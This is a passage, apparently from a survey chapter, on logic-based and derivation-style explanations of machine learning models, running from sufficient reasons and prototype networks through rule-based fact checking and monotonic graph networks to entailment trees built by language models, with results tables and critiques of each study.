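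There may also be too many sufficient reasons to list. Suppose a model has 20 yes-or-no features and outputs "approve" when at least 11 are "yes". If all 20 are "yes", any 11 of them form a sufficient reason, so there are 167,960 such reasons. For an applicant who wants a different result, the smallest changes that would produce it are more useful. In the loan example, both of these changes include the clean record.

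### Long reasons

Sufficient reasons often contain too many features for a person to take in. In Ignatiev and colleagues' experiment, where the datasets had 27 features on average, the reasons averaged 9 features for tree ensembles and nearly 20 for neural networks. Reasons for images are longer still, and they grow as the guarantee covers a wider radius. On MNIST, Bassan and colleagues' reasons contained an average of 59 of the 784 pixels at a radius of 0.007, and 219 at a radius of 0.012.

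The best defence of a long reason is that it may accurately describe a complicated function. If no small set of features fixes the output, a small set presented as sufficient is wrong. Bassan and colleagues checked the sets chosen by Anchors and SIS, two methods that estimate sufficiency without proving it. On MNIST, 25% of Anchors' sets and 22% of SIS's were sufficient. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 3% and 0%, even when the other features could vary only within a radius of 0.001.

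Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, argue that logic-based explanations are practical only for linear or monotonic models, and so are unsuitable for images. In a monotonic model, increasing a feature never lowers the output. The results above show that their claim is too strong, but those networks are all much smaller than ResNet50, a standard image classifier. Kelly and Chockler's own method searches for a small set of pixels that preserves the label when a chosen value, or another image, replaces the rest. It needed no access to the network's internals and took about 6 seconds per image on ResNet50.

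Keeping a label when all other pixels are masked is a much weaker kind of sufficiency than keeping it whatever values those pixels take. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, a few pixels are enough for the label "ladybug" when their program masks everything else. Restoring at most 20 more pixels from the same photograph changes the label to "eft", a young newt. Kelly and Chockler prove that their explanations are equivalent to logical ones, but the equivalence requires testing every possible replacement for the masked pixels, which their program doesn't do.

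### Inputs that cannot occur

The definition of a sufficient reason covers all combinations of feature values, including impossible ones. Suppose the bank accepts guarantors only for applicants with a steady income. Then the lack of a steady income is enough for a refusal. But $\{S\}$ fails the original definition, which requires a longer reason than necessary because the formula approves an impossible applicant with a clean record, a guarantor, a home and no steady income.

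The remedy is to add what we know about possible inputs as another premise. If $B(x)$ means that $x$ is possible, the condition becomes

$$\forall x \in F:\ \Big(B(x) \land \bigwedge_{i \in X} x_i = v_i\Big) \rightarrow \kappa(x) = c.$$

Gorji and Rubin (2022) and Cooper and Amgoud (2023) studied constraints of this kind, and Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023) extracted them from data. With such a constraint, the reason for the refusal shrinks from $\{S, G\}$ to $\{S\}$, and the derivation gains a premise about the bank's policy. If that premise is false, the derivation is valid but unsound. The risk is greater when constraints are extracted from data, since a combination may be missing from the data only because it is rare.

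Nobody can write down a formula for what counts as a possible photograph, so the small radius serves as a crude substitute. It excludes random noise, but also nearly every other photograph. Ordinary digital images have 256 brightness levels, so if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, neighbouring levels are about 0.004 apart, and a radius of 0.001 does not reach the next level. Bassan and colleagues' guarantee for CIFAR-10 is true of the network, but the original is the only ordinary image it covers.

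### Prototypes instead of pixels

Pixel values also make poor premises for human readers, who think of a picture in terms of objects and their parts. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) instead takes its premises from a later stage of the computation. It studies ProtoPNet, a type of network that compares regions of an image with prototypes, which are representative parts of training images. ProtoPNet takes the highest similarity score for each prototype and calculates a weighted sum of these scores for every label.

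In their illustration, a network distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins. The names of the prototypes are only for the reader's convenience.

| Prototype | Score | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal crests | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The totals are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the output is "royal penguin". ProtoPNet explains an output by showing the prototypes with the highest scores. If it shows only one, the explanation is that the image contains a royal beak with a score of 8, which implies that no other score is higher. But an image with an emperor beak at 6, a neck patch at 7, and otherwise the same scores also fits this explanation. Its totals are 137 for emperor and 115 for royal, so its output is "emperor penguin".

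An abductive latent explanation adds premises about the network's internal representation until they are sufficient for the output. In the version closest to ProtoPNet's own explanations, the program adds prototypes in order of their scores. The second highest score is 3, for the emperor neck patch, so all the remaining scores must be between 0 and 3. The worst case for "royal penguin" is a score of 3 for the emperor beak and the black back, and 0 for the royal crests. The totals would then be 81 for emperor and 95 for royal, so two prototypes are sufficient. The second prototype is evidence for the rival label, but the derivation must include it to rule out strong evidence for an emperor penguin elsewhere in the image. A list of features supporting "royal penguin" would not rule that out.

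Other versions use distances. If part of an image is at distance 1 from one prototype, and that prototype is at distance 5 from a second, the part's distance from the second must be between 4 and 6. Calculating these limits takes only arithmetic, so none of the versions needs a solver.

ProtoPNet allocates ten prototypes to each label, and Soria and colleagues found that the ten highest scores were seldom sufficient. On CUB200, a dataset of bird images, a sufficient explanation needed an average of 217 prototypes when the label was correct and 352 when it was incorrect. In the version that uses distances between prototypes, it needed an average of 671 pairs of image part and prototype for correct labels and all 98,000 possible pairs for incorrect ones. The number of prototypes varied widely between datasets. Correct labels needed about 9 for handwritten digits and 12 for cars, but 868 for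 CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with 100 possible labels.

Soria and colleagues accept that people cannot use explanations with thousands of items. They regard the length as a finding about these networks, whose usual short explanations look complete but are not. This is fair, but the explanations have another problem. The prototypes need not match any human concept, so a premise about a "royal beak" may refer to a similarity that a reader cannot see in the picture.

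### Steps that the model may not have taken

A sufficient reason is a set of premises and has no steps. This is easy to remedy, since anything that a solver can prove has a derivation. For the loan it took six lines. Bassan and colleagues give a toy network with three inputs, whose values are 0, 1 and 1, and two possible labels. If inputs 2 and 3 stay fixed while input 1 varies, the derivation is:

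1. Input 1 is between 0 and 1, and inputs 2 and 3 are both 1. (premise)
2. The hidden neurons have values between 3 and 5, between 3 and 5, and between 6 and 7. (from 1 and the network's weights)
3. The score for label 1 is between 15 and 22. (from 2 and the weights)
4. The score for label 2 is between 46 and 55. (from 2 and the weights)
5. The network outputs label 2. (from 3 and 4)

For example, the first hidden neuron adds twice input 1, twice input 2 and input 3, so its sum is between 0 + 2 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. The derivation is valid but uses more premises than it needs, since fixing input 3 alone also suffices. Its lines follow the network's layers and are true of its neurons, but they describe ranges over many inputs, while the network computes a single value for each neuron. For an image classifier, a derivation like this would have many thousands of lines of arithmetic.

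The result is proven to be functionally faithful. If the solver finds no counterexample, every input in the stated range with these feature values gets the same label. The proof doesn't rely on sampling, and a sceptic only has to check it. But it applies to the formula, so the formula has to match the program that actually runs. If the formula describes a simpler substitute, such as rules extracted from a graph network, the guarantee may not carry over to the original. Rounding can also cause a mismatch. Soria and colleagues sometimes had to widen their limits because standard software calculated distances too inaccurately.

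A sufficient reason need not be process-faithful, because its definition refers only to inputs and outputs. Suppose the bank's program checks the repayment record first and refuses the applicant as soon as it finds a problem there, without reading the entries for income and guarantor. $\{S, G\}$ is still a sufficient reason, and the six-line derivation from it is still sound. Another program could compute the same function but check income and guarantor first, and refuse this applicant without reading the record. Because the two programs compute the same function, they have the same sufficient reasons.

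Cuartas Granada and colleagues give an example in which every step of the computation is visible. An automaton reads the word "bbbbb" one letter at a time and accepts it. The third letter alone is sufficient for this result, because the automaton accepts every five-letter word with a "b" in that position. Anyone who traces the automaton's path would naturally credit the first two letters instead, because they already bring it to an accepting state. They conclude that tracing a computation does not reveal which inputs are needed for the result. Knowing that the third letter is sufficient also does not reveal that the automaton was in an accepting state before reading it. Researchers have to examine or alter a neural network's internal states to find out which path it took.

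## Derivations from explicit rules

A program that reaches its verdicts by applying explicit rules has steps that anyone can read. Such programs usually take their facts from a knowledge graph, a database in which most entries state that a relation holds between two entities, for example that London is located in England. Their rules have an if-then form, with one or more conditions and a single conclusion, and logicians call them Horn rules. An example comes from Gad-Elrab, Stepanova and colleagues (2019), in *ExFaKT*:

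$$\text{citizenOf}(X, Y) \leftarrow \text{mayorOf}(X, Z),\ \text{locatedIn}(Z, Y)$$

In words, if X is the mayor of Z, and Z is in Y, then X is a citizen of Y. Suppose we add a second rule, that if X is in Z and Z is in Y, then X is in Y. Three entries in the graph and the two rules then yield this derivation:

1. Sadiq Khan is the mayor of London. (from the graph)
2. London is in England. (from the graph)
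3. England is in the United Kingdom. (from the graph)
4. London is in the United Kingdom. (from 2 and 3, by the second rule)
5. Sadiq Khan is a citizen of the United Kingdom. (from 1 and 4, by the first rule)

The two rules are also premises. The first is only usually true, since a city can have a foreign mayor, so the derivation is valid but strictly speaking unsound. Kekatos and colleagues count a derivation from Horn rules as a formal method because a second program could check it. They exclude attention maps, which show how strongly a network weighted each part of its input.

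### Rewriting a claim into facts that are easier to find

Articles about London's mayor rarely mention his citizenship, so a search for a claim about it may find nothing. ExFaKT, a program by Gad-Elrab and colleagues, works backwards from the claim to facts that are easier to find. Their example is the claim that George Lucas influenced Christopher Nolan. The graph records that Nolan is a director and that Lucas directed *Star Wars* and *American Graffiti*.

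1. The program finds the claim neither in the graph nor in a collection of texts.
2. It finds a rule with a matching conclusion: Y influenced X if X is a director and Y directed something that inspired X.
3. The graph supplies everything except the inspiration. The program now needs evidence that *Star Wars* or *American Graffiti* inspired Nolan.
4. It finds a sentence stating that *Star Wars* did, which completes one explanation.
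5. Because text is less reliable than the graph, it also tries to derive this fact, using a rule that artists are inspired by works they like. If it finds that Nolan is an artist and liked *Star Wars*, it has a second explanation.

The program first explores explanations with few facts and few applications of rules, and it prefers facts from the graph.

Gad-Elrab and colleagues tested ExFaKT on 300 true claims, with about 20 rules for each relation, some mined automatically and others added by hand. ExFaKT found at least one explanation for 50% of the claims when it searched Wikipedia and 90% when it searched the web. Searching for the claims directly found evidence for 25% on Wikipedia and 41% on the web, and applying the rules to the graph without text explained 7%. In a separate test on 1,763 true claims, using only automatically mined rules, ExFaKT explained 35%, while a direct search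 of Wikipedia found evidence for 20%.

Crowd workers then judged the 300 claims from the explanations alone. They took an average of 27 seconds with ExFaKT's explanations and 51 seconds with ordinary search results. Among claims with any explanation, 87% (Wikipedia) and 97% (web) had at least one explanation in the top five that led most workers to judge the claim true. For the automatically mined rules, the figure was 64%.

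A serious weakness of this study is that every claim in it was true. Someone who always answered "yes" would have made no mistakes, so the results don't show whether the explanations would also persuade people of false claims. The workers also often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.35 for the Wikipedia explanations and 0.03 for those from the web.

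### Why a missing derivation does not refute a claim

If a program finds no derivation of a claim, the claim may be false, but the graph may also lack a fact or the program may lack a rule. Under the open-world assumption, anything absent from the graph is unknown, not false. *A hierarchy of faithfulness criteria for knowledge base completion* (Mashkova and Hoehndorf, 2026) uses this assumption to distinguish statements that the recorded knowledge entails, those it contradicts and those it leaves undetermined. These correspond to the verdicts "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information".

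Rules for "is a citizen of" cannot refute a claim of citizenship, because they only derive citizenships and a refutation must derive the claim's negation. ExFaKT treats "is not a citizen of" as a separate relation with its own rules. To see whether people could write such rules, Gad-Elrab and colleagues gave ten students 20 minutes of instruction and then half an hour to write some. The students wrote 69 supporting rules, 10 of them invalid, and 27 refuting rules, 5 of them invalid. One invalid rule was that the leader of an organisation is not a member of it.

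Classifiers that predict missing facts often ignore the open-world problem. Mashkova and Hoehndorf point out that standard training treats every unrecorded fact as false, which pushes plausible new facts and impossible ones towards the same low scores. They tested seven models against four increasingly strict criteria, and none satisfied all four. The strictest criterion also requires a model to rank undetermined statements by the proportion of possible situations in which they are true, given the recorded knowledge. In one small example, the new statement is true in 425 of 576 situations, or 0.74. This proportion measures how much the knowledge leaves open, and it is a probability only if all the situations are equally likely.

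### Weighing rules that conflict

In *Explainable Fact Checking with Probabilistic Answer Set Programming*, Ahmadi, Lee and colleagues (2019) mined both supporting and refuting rules from DBpedia, a knowledge graph based on Wikipedia. One refuting rule is that people did not found companies older than themselves. It refutes the claim that Elon Musk founded Chevrolet, since Chevrolet dates from 1911 and Musk was born in 1971. A supporting rule applies to the claim that William Durant founded Chevrolet, because he was a key person there and founded General Motors, which also makes cars. If the graph lacks the fact that Chevrolet makes cars, the program searches the web for it.

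Mined rules have exceptions, so a supporting rule and a refuting rule can apply to the same claim. In answer set programming, a solver looks for sets of facts, each given or derived, that satisfy all the rules. The probabilistic version also allows sets that break some rules. Each rule has a support $s$ between 0 and 1, which measures how well it fits the examples, and a weight of $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$. A set's probability is proportional to $e$ raised to the sum of the weights of the rules it satisfies. A further rule, which no set may break, excludes any set that contains both a claim and its negation.

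Suppose the facts are certain, one rule with support 0.75 favours a claim, and another with support 0.97 favours its negation. The set with the claim scores 0.75/0.25 = 3, the set with the negation scores 0.97/0.03 ≈ 32.3, and the set with neither scores 1. The negation therefore has a probability of 32.3/36.3, or about 0.89. Without weights, the two rules would contradict each other and the claim would remain undecided.

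One of the published examples is hard to reconcile with this formula. The program accepts Glen Cook as the author of *Cold Copper Tears* because he wrote its sequel and because the book before it belongs to a genre he writes in. The rules behind these two reasons have supports of 0.13 and 0.02, so their weights are negative, and the set without the claim should have scored higher.

Ahmadi and colleagues tested 2,400 claims about four relations. The table gives the results for places of death, averaged over three sets of 100 true and 100 false claims.

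| Method | True claims: correct, wrong, undecided | False claims: correct, wrong, undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Learned classifier | 96, 4, 0 | 7, 93, 0 |
| Rules without weights | 1, 0, 99 | 0, 0, 100 |
| Weighted rules | 58, 0, 42 | 62, 11, 28 |
| Weighted rules and web evidence | 62, 21, 17 | 78, 5, 17 |

The classifier labeled almost every claim true. The weighted rules made far fewer mistakes but left many claims undecided, as the open-world assumption requires when no rule applies. Web evidence left fewer claims undecided but introduced errors among the true ones.

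A derivation also makes weak reasoning easy to notice. The program rejected the claim that Michael White studied at the University of Texas at Austin on the grounds that he worked there and had studied at two other institutions. Many people work at a university where they once studied, and someone who has studied at two universities may have studied at a third.

### Graph networks that match a set of rules

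A graph neural network gives each entity a list of numbers and updates the list over several layers by combining it with the lists of neighbouring entities. It predicts new facts from the final numbers and contains no rules. *Explainable GNN-Based Models over Knowledge Graphs*, by Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, presents a restricted network whose predictions always match derivations from Horn rules. Its weights are never negative, it combines neighbours' lists by taking the maximum at each position, and the functions it applies to the results never decrease as their inputs increase.

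With these restrictions, adding facts to the graph or merging two entities into one can never remove a prediction. Merging could lower a sum over neighbours, but not a maximum. Horn rules have the same two properties. Tena Cucala and colleagues proved that each such network has a finite set of Horn rules that, applied once to any graph, derives exactly the facts the network predicts.

We can check whether the network follows a particular rule by running it once. To test the rule that if Y is a sibling of X, then X is a sibling of Y, we give the network a graph with a single fact, that b is a sibling of a. If it predicts that a is a sibling of b, it will make the corresponding prediction in every graph that contains such a fact, because adding facts never removes a prediction. Listing all the rules can take a lot of computation, so Tena Cucala and colleagues extracted only those with at most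 two conditions. They extracted between 22 and 90,467 rules per benchmark, which together found nearly as many of the missing facts as the networks did.

The network's main limitation is that it can predict a relation only between two entities that already occur together in some fact. It can't learn either of the rules in the derivation about Sadiq Khan, because each can connect two entities that share no fact in the graph. On one benchmark it found only 34.6% of the missing facts, compared with 43.6% for AnyBURL, a program that mines rules directly. When the test included only pairs of entities that already shared a fact, the network found 72.6%.

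Later work relaxed some restrictions. *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog* (2023) extended the result to networks that add up the numbers of each entity's neighbours, using rules that can require two entities to be different. Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau (2025), in *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions*, added a function that scores any pair of entities, whether or not they share a fact. Many common scoring functions work if their parameters are non-negative, but distance-based functions do not, because they subtract one entity's numbers from another's.

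### When extracted rules are unsound for the network

A rule is sound for a network if, in every possible graph, the network predicts everything the rule derives. This differs from the soundness of a derivation, since a rule can describe a network correctly yet be false about the world.

In *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) studied R-GCN, a popular network that can have negative weights. They trained it on data generated by simple rules, such as "if R holds between X and Y, then so does S". The network reached 99.66% accuracy on one dataset, yet they proved that no Horn rule was sound for it. For each relation the network could predict, they found a pattern of neighbours that lowers the score. With enough copies of the pattern, the score falls below the threshold for a prediction, even when the graph satisfies a rule's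 conditions.

The proof covers all possible graphs, including those whose nodes have unrealistically many neighbours, so a rule that fails this test may still hold in every graph that arises in practice. Morris and colleagues suggest studying relaxed definitions of soundness.

Removing the negative weights made the rules sound again. This barely reduced performance on data generated by Horn rules alone, but reduced it much more on data that also included rules with exceptions, such as "if R holds between X and Y, then so does T, unless S holds between Y and something else". A network cannot represent the exception if adding facts never removes any of its predictions. Morris and colleagues also tried setting only some weights to zero. The table shows the results on one of the mixed datasets.

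| Relations whose scores extra facts cannot lower | Accuracy | Original Horn rules that are sound for the network |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.0% | 0% |
| 9% | 79.5% | 0% |
| 27% | 71.1% | 8% |
| 55% | 69.6% | 30% |
| 100% | 66.9% | 52% |

*Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (Morris and Horrocks, 2025) examines networks that average the numbers of each entity's neighbours and have no negative weights. If a rule requires an entity to have a neighbour with a certain property, adding many neighbours without that property brings the average close to zero. The rule can therefore be sound only if any neighbour joined by the same kind of link is enough, with or without the property. As a result, the sound rules that never withdraw a conclusion refer only to the entity's own properties and the kinds of link it has.

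For each prediction, however, Morris and Horrocks can construct a more specific sound rule. It describes all the surroundings that affect the prediction and prevents dilution by limiting the number of neighbours. On a benchmark about universities, these rules had 25 conditions on average, but one of the simple rules was enough for all but 22 of the 1,990 correct predictions.

Some of the rules were absurd. One had no conditions and concluded that everything is a publication. The network had learned this rule because publications in the benchmark have no incoming links, which left the network with no evidence to distinguish them by. A derivation from the rule can correctly conclude that an article is a publication and accurately describe how the network behaves, but it gives no good reason to believe the conclusion. The network's accuracy on this benchmark was 91.5%, so the problem would not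 have been apparent from its score alone.

### Global rules from explanations of single predictions

*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) starts from sufficient reasons for individual predictions instead of restricting the network. Its method applies to Simple Graph Convolution, a network whose scores are weighted sums of its inputs. In three of the four datasets, the network assigns a topic to a scientific paper using the words in that paper and in others up to two citation links away.

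For each paper, the program finds a minimal set of word occurrences that is enough to determine the topic. This guarantee is weaker than usual because it covers removing other words but not adding new ones. The program then replaces each occurrence with a condition such as "this word occurs in the reason, in a paper one link away". Finally, it trains a decision tree to predict the network's output from these conditions and turns each path through the tree into a rule.

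The table shows how often the rules and the network gave the same label on test data. LogicXGNN is an earlier method that builds rules from whole neighbourhoods.

| Dataset | Agreement, new method | Rules | Agreement, LogicXGNN | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAShapes (synthetic) | 100% | 6 | 100% | 4 |
| Cora | 90.7% | 77 | 78.6% | 318 |
| Citeseer | 83.5% | 72 | 76.6% | 445 |
| PubMed | 99.9% | 31 | 69.7% | 153 |

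Cavalcante and Rocha acknowledge that the global rules, unlike the sufficient reasons, are not backed by a proof. The sufficient reasons are much longer than the rules, with a median of 292 word occurrences on PubMed and a maximum of 45,288.

The agreement figures probably overstate how well the rules predict the network's output. The program computes each sufficient reason for a label the network has already given, so the conditions in the rules depend on that label. If "genetic" counts towards only one topic, for example, it will appear mainly in reasons for that topic, and the tree can use it to recover the label. Applying the rules to a new paper therefore requires running the network on it first.

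## Trees of entailed sentences

An explicit rule applies only to facts written with the predicates it uses, such as "mayorOf" and "locatedIn". When the facts and rules are ordinary sentences, a program needs another way to decide whether one sentence follows from others. A trained language model can decide this, and the standard is then textual entailment as judged by the model.

### From invented rules to school science

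Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, trained a language model, T5-11B, to write derivations from short lists of invented facts and rules in English. For example:

1. Charlie is blue. (fact)
2. Charlie is kind. (from 1 and the rule that anyone blue is kind)
3. Charlie is young. (from 2 and the rule that kind people are young)
4. Charlie is big. (fact)
5. Charlie is quiet. (from 3, 4 and the rule that anyone big and young is quiet)

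They compared two methods. In one, the model writes the answer and the whole derivation at once. In the other, the model writes a single new conclusion, the program adds it to the list of facts, and the process repeats until nothing new follows. After training on derivations with a depth of at most three, the all-at-once model answered 72.9% of the questions at depth five correctly but gave a correct derivation for only 27.4%. The step-by-step model answered 98.9% correctly and gave a correct derivation for 87.8%. So a correct answer from the all-at-once model was weak evidence that its derivation was correct. A drawback of the step-by-step method is that it derives everything it can before it looks for the statement in question.

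Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, applied the idea to school science. An entailment tree is a derivation in ordinary sentences in which each step meets the standard of textual entailment. Their dataset, EntailmentBank, has trees for 1,840 questions, with an average of 7.6 sentences and 3.2 steps. Trained annotators spent about 20 minutes on each. A model trained on these trees wrote the following one, without any source text, to explain why cheese won't melt in a fridge:

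1. If something is put in a cold place, it will remain cold. (premise)
2. A refrigerator is used for cooling things. (premise)
3. If something is put in a refrigerator, it will remain cold. (from 1 and 2)
4. Cheese is put in the fridge. (premise)
5. The cheese will remain cold in the refrigerator. (from 3 and 4)
6. Cold objects do not melt in cold temperatures. (premise)
7. Cheese will not melt in the refrigerator. (from 5 and 6)

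Dalvi and colleagues present this as a good example, and most readers would accept each step, but premise 6 is too general. If we replace the cheese with an ice cube, the steps are just as convincing, but the conclusion is false because a fridge is above freezing point.

The model did much worse when it had to find its own premises. Given exactly the right premises, it reproduced the annotators' tree perfectly for 35.3% of the test questions. This fell to 25.6% when irrelevant sentences were mixed in, and to 2.9% when the model had to search a whole collection of science facts. These scores understate how many trees were valid, because they count a tree as wrong if it reaches the conclusion in two steps where the annotators used one. When people rated 50 of the trees built from the right premises, they accepted 58%. Real mistakes were still common, and among the invalid steps in a sample,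 41% just repeated a premise and 47% drew a conclusion that did not follow.

### How Entailer chooses an answer

In EntailmentBank's tasks, the model receives the correct answer and has to explain it. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Entailer*, used derivations to choose the answer. Their program works on multiple-choice questions as follows:

1. It turns each option into a statement, such as "A magnet will stick to a belt buckle."
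2. A language model proposes premises that may entail the statement.
3. The program asks the same model whether each premise is true and, separately, whether the premises entail the statement. The probability that the model assigns to the reply "true" is the score.
4. The program multiplies these scores. It can repeat steps 2 and 3 several times and keep the best set of premises.
5. It treats each premise as a new statement and looks for premises that entail it. It keeps the result only if this raises the premise's score.
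6. It chooses the option whose derivation has the highest score.

If $s_d(p)$ is the model's direct score for a premise $p$, and $s_e$ is its score for the entailment, then the score of a derivation of $H$ from premises $p_1, \dots, p_n$ is

$$s_r(H) = s_e \prod_{i} s(p_i), \qquad s(p_i) = \max\big(s_d(p_i),\, s_r(p_i)\big).$$

The method helps most when the model gives a statement a middling score but gives high scores to premises that entail it. For example, "A suit of armor conducts electricity" follows from the premises that a suit of armor is made of metal and that metals conduct electricity. If the statement's direct score is 0.6, the premises score 0.98 and 0.97, and the entailment scores 0.99, then the derivation scores about 0.94, the product of the premise and entailment scores. Multiplying treats these scores as independent probabilities, which they may not be.

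A model trained only on good trees would not learn to recognise bad ones. Tafjord and colleagues therefore had an early version of their model write derivations of wrong answers, such as "A rabbit has six legs" from "A rabbit is an animal" and "Animals have six legs". Crowd workers then labelled the premises and entailments as true or false. In this example, the entailment is valid but the second premise is false.

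Choosing answers by derivation did not reduce accuracy. On OBQA, a set of 500 science questions, Entailer scored 75.2%, the same as when the model answered directly. On QuaRTz, which covers relationships between quantities, it scored 75.4%, compared with 74.1% for direct answers, but the difference was not significant. Derivation was slower, taking about six minutes for a question with four options.

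### User ratings and mistakes

Six people from the developers' institute compared one-step derivations from Entailer with explanations from Macaw, a question-answering system that writes explanations as free text. They saw 100 pairs and did not know which system had written which explanation. They judged that the conclusion clearly followed from the premises in over 70% of Entailer's derivations and 34% of Macaw's explanations. They accepted about 90% of Entailer's premises. They preferred Entailer's explanation in 57% of the pairs and Macaw's in 23%.

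All 100 questions had been answered correctly, so the ratings don't show whether people would also accept derivations of wrong answers. ExFaKT's user study has the same limitation, because every claim in it was true. Some derivations of wrong answers are quite persuasive. For example, Entailer derived "In a desert, plants grow closer together" partly from the false premise that a shortage of water forces plants together to conserve it.

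Tafjord and colleagues examined the 51 OBQA questions that Entailer got wrong and the direct method got right. They attributed 33% of these errors to a false premise, 20% to a faulty question, and 47% to bad reasoning. The most common reasoning fault, at 20%, was a premise that nearly repeated the answer. Such a premise tends to get a high score whenever the answer does, so the derivation adds little to the direct answer. Other mistakes were ordinary fallacies. For example, Entailer inferred from "Cooking food requires heating the food" and "Fire can be used to heat things" that cooking requires a fire.

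### Repairing conflicting beliefs

Entailer scores each derivation separately, so the premises it accepts for one answer can conflict with those it accepts for another. *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) presents REFLEX, a program that collects the statements a model labels true about a question and removes the conflicts among them.

REFLEX starts from the answer options and uses Entailer's model to propose premises, then premises for those premises, and so on. It does the same for the negation of each statement. It then queries the model about whether each statement is true. The resulting graph averages more than 350 nodes per question. Three kinds of constraint connect the nodes: premises entail their conclusion, a statement and its negation have opposite truth values, and one answer option is correct.

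A solver then makes the graph consistent by reversing true-or-false labels or dropping constraints, looking for the combination with the lowest total penalty. The penalty is $e^{9(c-1)}$ for reversing a label and $1.02\,e^{36(c-1)}$ for dropping an entailment, apart from an adjustment at the edge of the graph, where $c$ is the model's confidence in that label or entailment. These formulas spread out the raw confidences, most of which are close to 0 or 1.

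In one of the published examples, the question is what happens when ice is heated. The model affirmed two statements, that heating ice will cause it to melt and that melting will result in a puddle. It also affirmed that together they entail that heating ice will leave a puddle. Yet when REFLEX asked about this third statement directly, the model labelled it false. There are four ways to remove the conflict, shown here with invented confidences:

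| Repair | Model's confidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reject "Heating ice will cause the ice to melt" | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Reject "Melting will result in a puddle" | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Accept "Heating ice will leave a puddle" | 0.85 in "false" | 0.26 |
| Drop the entailment | 0.98 | 0.50 |

The solver would accept the third statement, which is the correct answer. But the result depends on the numbers. If the confidence in the entailment were 0.96, the penalty for dropping it would be only 0.24, and the solver would leave the mistake in place. The published example had further evidence for the correction, because the model had also labelled "Heating ice will not leave a puddle" as false, and a statement and its negation cannot both be false.

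Kassner and colleagues measured consistency as the share of constraints with true-labelled premises whose conclusion was also labelled true.

| Dataset | Consistency before | Consistency after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| OBQA | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

The gain in consistency is unsurprising, since the solver minimises conflicts of this kind. Accuracy barely changed, so a more consistent set of beliefs was hardly more likely to contain the right answer. The same kind of repair that corrected the puddle example can also introduce a mistake. The model was confident that a river delta is a kind of water reservoir and that a water reservoir could always provide freshwater, so the solver reversed the model's correct judgement that river deltas could not always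 provide freshwater.

### What it means for a model to believe a premise

Both projects count a model as believing a statement if it answers "yes" when asked whether the statement is true. They acknowledge a fuller notion of belief, on which an agent believes a statement if it acts as if the statement were true. They also mention, but did not use, a stricter test that would require the model to affirm the statement's paraphrases and implications as well.

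A model can pass the simple test for each of several statements that nobody could sensibly believe together. Entailer's model affirmed both that giraffes give live birth and that spiders do when asked separately, and it was more confident about the spiders. Before the repairs, the model did not affirm the conclusion of 12% to 14% of the constraints whose premises it affirmed. Not all of these were failures to draw a good inference, because the model also proposed bad inferences. One concluded that some people don't mind not breathing for an hour, because some don't mind not moving for an hour and breathing is a kind of movement.

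The scores also depend on training. Tafjord and colleagues trained the model on 7,013 premises labelled by crowd workers, so a high score is partly a prediction of what crowd workers would accept. A "yes" also does not show that the model used the premise when it answered the original question directly. "The model believes the premise" therefore means only that the model rates "true" as the more likely reply when asked about this sentence in these words. The scores are still useful for finding and correcting false premises.

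Asking the model to affirm a premise is less useful as a check on the premise, because whatever led the model to write a false sentence may also lead it to affirm the sentence. *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) tested self-checking on questions that require facts from several passages. When five models checked each of their own reasoning steps, average accuracy fell from 76.7% to 75.2%. The evidence is indirect, because these models had no special training in checking and judged their steps against passages instead of from memory.

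Using a separate model to check the steps worked much better. Kwon and colleagues trained a verifier on 11,500 examples of valid and invalid steps. A valid step states one relation between two entities, and the passages must support it. When the verifier finds a fault, it explains the fault and the first model tries again. This raised accuracy by an average of 8.8 percentage points. One language model helped to select the test questions, create the verifier's training data and grade the answers, which could have favoured the method. But the share of answers that exactly matched the reference, which can be measured without a model as a judge, also rose from 52.4% to 61.5%.

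Kwon and colleagues removed the 3% to 14% of questions, depending on the dataset, for which they could not find a chain of supported steps to the reference answer. A system can only get these right by guessing, using outside knowledge or taking a step that the passages do not support.

### Separate judgements and a fixed rule

Stacey, Minervini and colleagues, in *Atomic Inference for NLI with Generated Facts as Atoms* (2023), used a much shallower derivation. Their task is to decide whether a text entails a statement, contradicts it or does neither. A language model first breaks the text into a list of facts. A classifier then judges each fact separately against the statement, and a fixed rule combines the judgements:

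1. If any fact contradicts the statement, the output is "contradiction".
2. Otherwise, if any fact entails the statement, the output is "entailment".
3. Otherwise, the output is "neutral".

Suppose the statement is "Toronto Sun Publishing acquired the Ottawa Sun in the late nineties" and one fact in the list is that the company acquired the newspaper in 1988. If the classifier judges that this fact contradicts the statement, the output is "contradiction" whatever the other facts are. A reader can see which fact led to the output, but not why the classifier judged that it contradicts the statement.

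In its basic form, the method reduced accuracy. Stacey and colleagues improved it by training the classifier on lists of facts and by giving a language model the statement and asking it for one extra fact. The table gives accuracy in per cent for classifiers trained on ANLI, a deliberately difficult dataset. The other three columns give their accuracy on datasets they were not trained on.

| What the classifier judges | ANLI | ConTRoL | RTE | WNLI |
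|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 58.5 | 53.7 | 85.0 | 59.6 |
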